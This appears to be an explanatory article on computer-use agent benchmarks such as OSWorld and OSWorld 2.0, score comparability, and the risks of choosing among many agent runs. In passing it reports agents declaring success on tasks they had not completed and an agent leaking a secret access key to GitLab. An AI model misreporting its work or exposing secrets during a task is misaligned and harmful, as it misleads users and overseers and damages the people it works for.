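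HIPPO's lead over the students was about two points, within the margin of error. Clearly higher single-run scores followed in April, when Laiye's OpenAPA framework reached 78.3% and H Company's Holo3 averaged 80.4% over two evaluations. By August, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% using only the mouse and keyboard, and Intelligence Indeed's agent, which can also run code, had reached 90.2%. Nine months earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 62.9% under the same conditions as Fable 5. That 23-point rise is about three times what Simular gained by choosing among ten GPT-5 runs.

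Scores seem to have changed little since then. Steel.dev, a site that tracks AI benchmarks, lists published OSWorld results. In October 2026 the highest was 86.1%, from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, followed by three Claude models at 85.0% to 85.4%. About a tenth of the tasks contain serious errors, so there may not be much room for higher scores.

Simular says Agent S was the first to reach human-level performance, but TheAGI Company reported 76.26% for its OSAgent in October 2025, two months before Simular's 72.6%. However, TheAGI Company had trained OSAgent on OSWorld's virtual machines, and its score isn't on the official leaderboard.

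There is less evidence on whether extra runs would still help today's agents. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents*, Lee and Choi (2026) tested small open models that people can run on their own hardware. In one experiment, a planning model proposed up to four plans at each step and a judge picked one, much as in GTA1. More plans raised the score, partly because the judge could skip plans with formatting errors. But the number of tokens processed rose faster than the score, and the agent still did worse than the same model working alone.

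This did not test Behavior Best-of-N, which compares finished runs, but another of Lee and Choi's results suggests that the method could help small models. When they raised the step limit from 15 to 100, the agents ran out of steps less often but more often declared success on tasks they hadn't completed, so the success rate barely changed. A judge could catch some of these false successes. In Simular's test, choosing among ten runs added 7.6 points to the score of Qwen3-VL-30B, a small model that Lee and Choi also used.

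Models have also become better judges. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected about 67,000 human labels on the individual steps of agents' runs. They then gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol whole runs, some with hundreds of screenshots, and asked it for the same labels. The model matched the human verdict on whether the agent had completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for a second human reviewer. It was much worse at recognizing impossible subgoals, using that label in 5.1% of cases, compared with 15.3% for people. Tasks in OSWorld-Pro have about nine subgoals each, so even this model could misjudge a fair number of runs.

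A better judge can add little to scores on OSWorld. If an agent solves 86% of the tasks in one run, choosing among several runs can add at most 14 points, and faulty grading scripts probably account for some of those. A better judge could add more on a harder benchmark.

### Longer tasks and the human baseline

Xie and colleagues have directed visitors to such a benchmark, OSWorld 2.0, since June 2026. It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes on the original. One task is to file an expense claim. The agent has to read the guidelines, find receipts in the user's email and charges on a bank's website, and copy employee details from an earlier report. A new email may arrive partway through and change what the claim should include.

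The grading scripts run an average of 27 checks per task and produce two scores. Full completion, which Epoch AI uses in its chart, counts only tasks where every check passes. The partial score is the average share of the available credit. In a task about booking vaccinations, for instance, Claude Opus 4.7 booked three of the four the patient needed and got a partial score of 0.4 but no credit for full completion.

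At the launch, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, fully completing 20.6% of the tasks and earning a partial score of 54.8%. It had scored 83.5% on the original OSWorld, about 11 points above the students. In XLANG Lab's comparison by task length, no model completed any task that takes people more than 163 minutes. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, the agents generally handled the individual programs well but failed because they lost track of requirements, missed messages that arrived during the task, or guessed when they should have asked the user. They also spent less than 7% of their effort noticing and repairing their own mistakes.

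In August, Simular announced that Sai, its commercial agent, had "achieved a 73% success rate" on OSWorld 2.0. That figure is a partial score, and Sai fully completed 28.25% of the tasks. The 73% is therefore not directly comparable to Agent S3's 72.6% on the original benchmark.

| Agent | Version of the benchmark | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0, June release | 20.6% | 54.8% |
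| Sai, August | 2.0 | 28.3% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | Not stated | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.0, August release with changes | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Sai, October | 2.1 | 41.7% | 77.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | Probably 2.1 | 44.3% | 77.7% |

In early December 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard kept by Snorkel AI, a data company that helped with the benchmark, at 44.3% full completion. The leaderboard has another entry for the same model at the same effort setting, at 31.4%. Snorkel does not explain the difference, but the higher entry's partial score matches the one Simular reports for Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.1, a later release. Sai's full completion rose by a similar amount, about 13 points, between its August and October results. Simular may have improved Sai between those results, but a good part of the apparent progress since June probably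 comes from changes to the test.

Companies also run the benchmark differently. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2* notes that Anthropic changed some tasks and grading for Fable 5.1, and that OpenAI's 72.6% partial score for GPT-6 Astra covers only the offline tasks. That subset has 82 of the 108 tasks, according to *RSIAgent* (2026). Google's 69.2% for Gemini 4 Argon uses the same subset and is the best of three complete evaluations. This differs from Simular's selection method because Google could pick the best evaluation only after seeing the scores.

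These leaderboards don't include a human score. During quality control, XLANG Lab had two people complete every task, which shows that the tasks are possible but not how often a typical user would succeed. Someone working for an hour and a half could also easily miss one of 27 checks. So it would be wrong to assume that people score near 100%, or to treat 44% as less than half of human ability.

OSWorld-Pro gives a clearer reason to doubt that 72.36% represents human ability at computer work. Its 305 tasks use more applications than OSWorld's, and some run on unfamiliar versions of Linux. MiniMax M3 scored 75.2% on OSWorld, slightly above the students, but completed only 28.9% of the OSWorld-Pro tasks and 10.1% of those on unfamiliar systems. Only 39% of its clicks made progress toward a subgoal, compared with 92.5% for Opus 4.8. In one run it kept missing the button to close a window, a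 problem that a student who could do three quarters of the OSWorld tasks would surely not have.

The strongest models' scores fell much less. Opus 4.8 came first with 77.7%, and Opus 5 scored 75.7%, down from 83.4% on OSWorld. But about a quarter of Opus 4.8's dragging and pointer-moving actions made no progress, and Wang and colleagues found that Opus 5 once spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to its goal.

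Long tasks also make it harder to afford many runs. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task on OSWorld 2.0, so ten runs would cost over $700 before any judging. Splitting one run's steps among several shorter runs would not work well. In Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 has a partial score of 49.1% with 500 steps and 20.3% with 150. Simular does report a higher score for Sai on OSWorld 2.1 "counting repeated runs" (79.4% instead of 77.3%), but it leads with the lower figure and does not explain how it counted the runs.

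### Using the method on a real computer

Behavior Best-of-N requires every run to start from the same state and not affect the other runs. Researchers can easily arrange this on a benchmark by copying the virtual machine, but a user's online accounts are harder to copy.

Suppose someone asks the agent to order two boxes of printer paper. The software makes ten copies of the user's virtual machine, all with the same login for an online shop. Each copy has its own files and browser, but the shopping cart is on the shop's server. In one copy, the agent puts two boxes in the cart. A minute later, the agent in another copy opens the cart, finds two boxes already there, and either pays for them or adds two more. The shop may end up with several orders, some for the wrong amount.

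The judge then reads the ten narratives and picks a run that ordered two boxes. Deleting the other nine machines does not cancel their orders. The narratives may also be unreliable, since boxes added by one run can appear to have been added by another. Running them one after another would not fix this, because each run would start with the previous run's order already in the account.

In the limitations section of its paper, Simular argues that identical starting states are standard in research and also available in many practical deployments, where agents work in virtual machines that a company can save and duplicate. It attributes the remaining interference through shared online accounts to limits in the current infrastructure for computer-use agents in general, not to its own method.

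That is only partly convincing. Any agent can send a bad email, but extra runs make this more likely, just as they make success more likely. If a single run has a 5% chance of doing something irreversible and harmful, the Pass@N formula gives a 40% chance that at least one of ten independent runs does so. The judge can discard a bad run's files, but emails that the run already sent stay sent.

Such accidents happen on OSWorld 2.0. In one case, an agent uploaded a software project to GitLab, a code-sharing site, without noticing that one of the files contained a secret access key. If one of ten runs did this on the real site, the key would be exposed even if the judge chose another run.

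An agent could stop each run just before the irreversible step, let the judge choose, and continue only the chosen run. This might work for the paper order, where payment comes last. It would work less well when the agent has to send a message and wait for the answer before continuing. Some OSWorld 2.0 tasks require the agent to ask the user a question, and with ten runs, one user could get questions from all ten.

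XLANG Lab avoided the problem of shared accounts by building its own versions of 31 websites and services, including email and banking, so that it can reset them before every run, which it could not do with a real bank.

The method is better suited to work on local files. Ten runs can edit ten copies of a spreadsheet or photo, and the user receives only the chosen copy. Many of the original OSWorld tasks involve this kind of work. The software still has to transfer the result back to the user's machine, and the user may have changed the file during the run, which takes a quarter of an hour on average.

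For Sai, Simular emphasizes another way to make an agent reliable. Sai works on its own cloud desktop. After completing a new task, it saves the solution as code it can rerun. Simular says this makes the hundredth invoice cheaper to process than the first.
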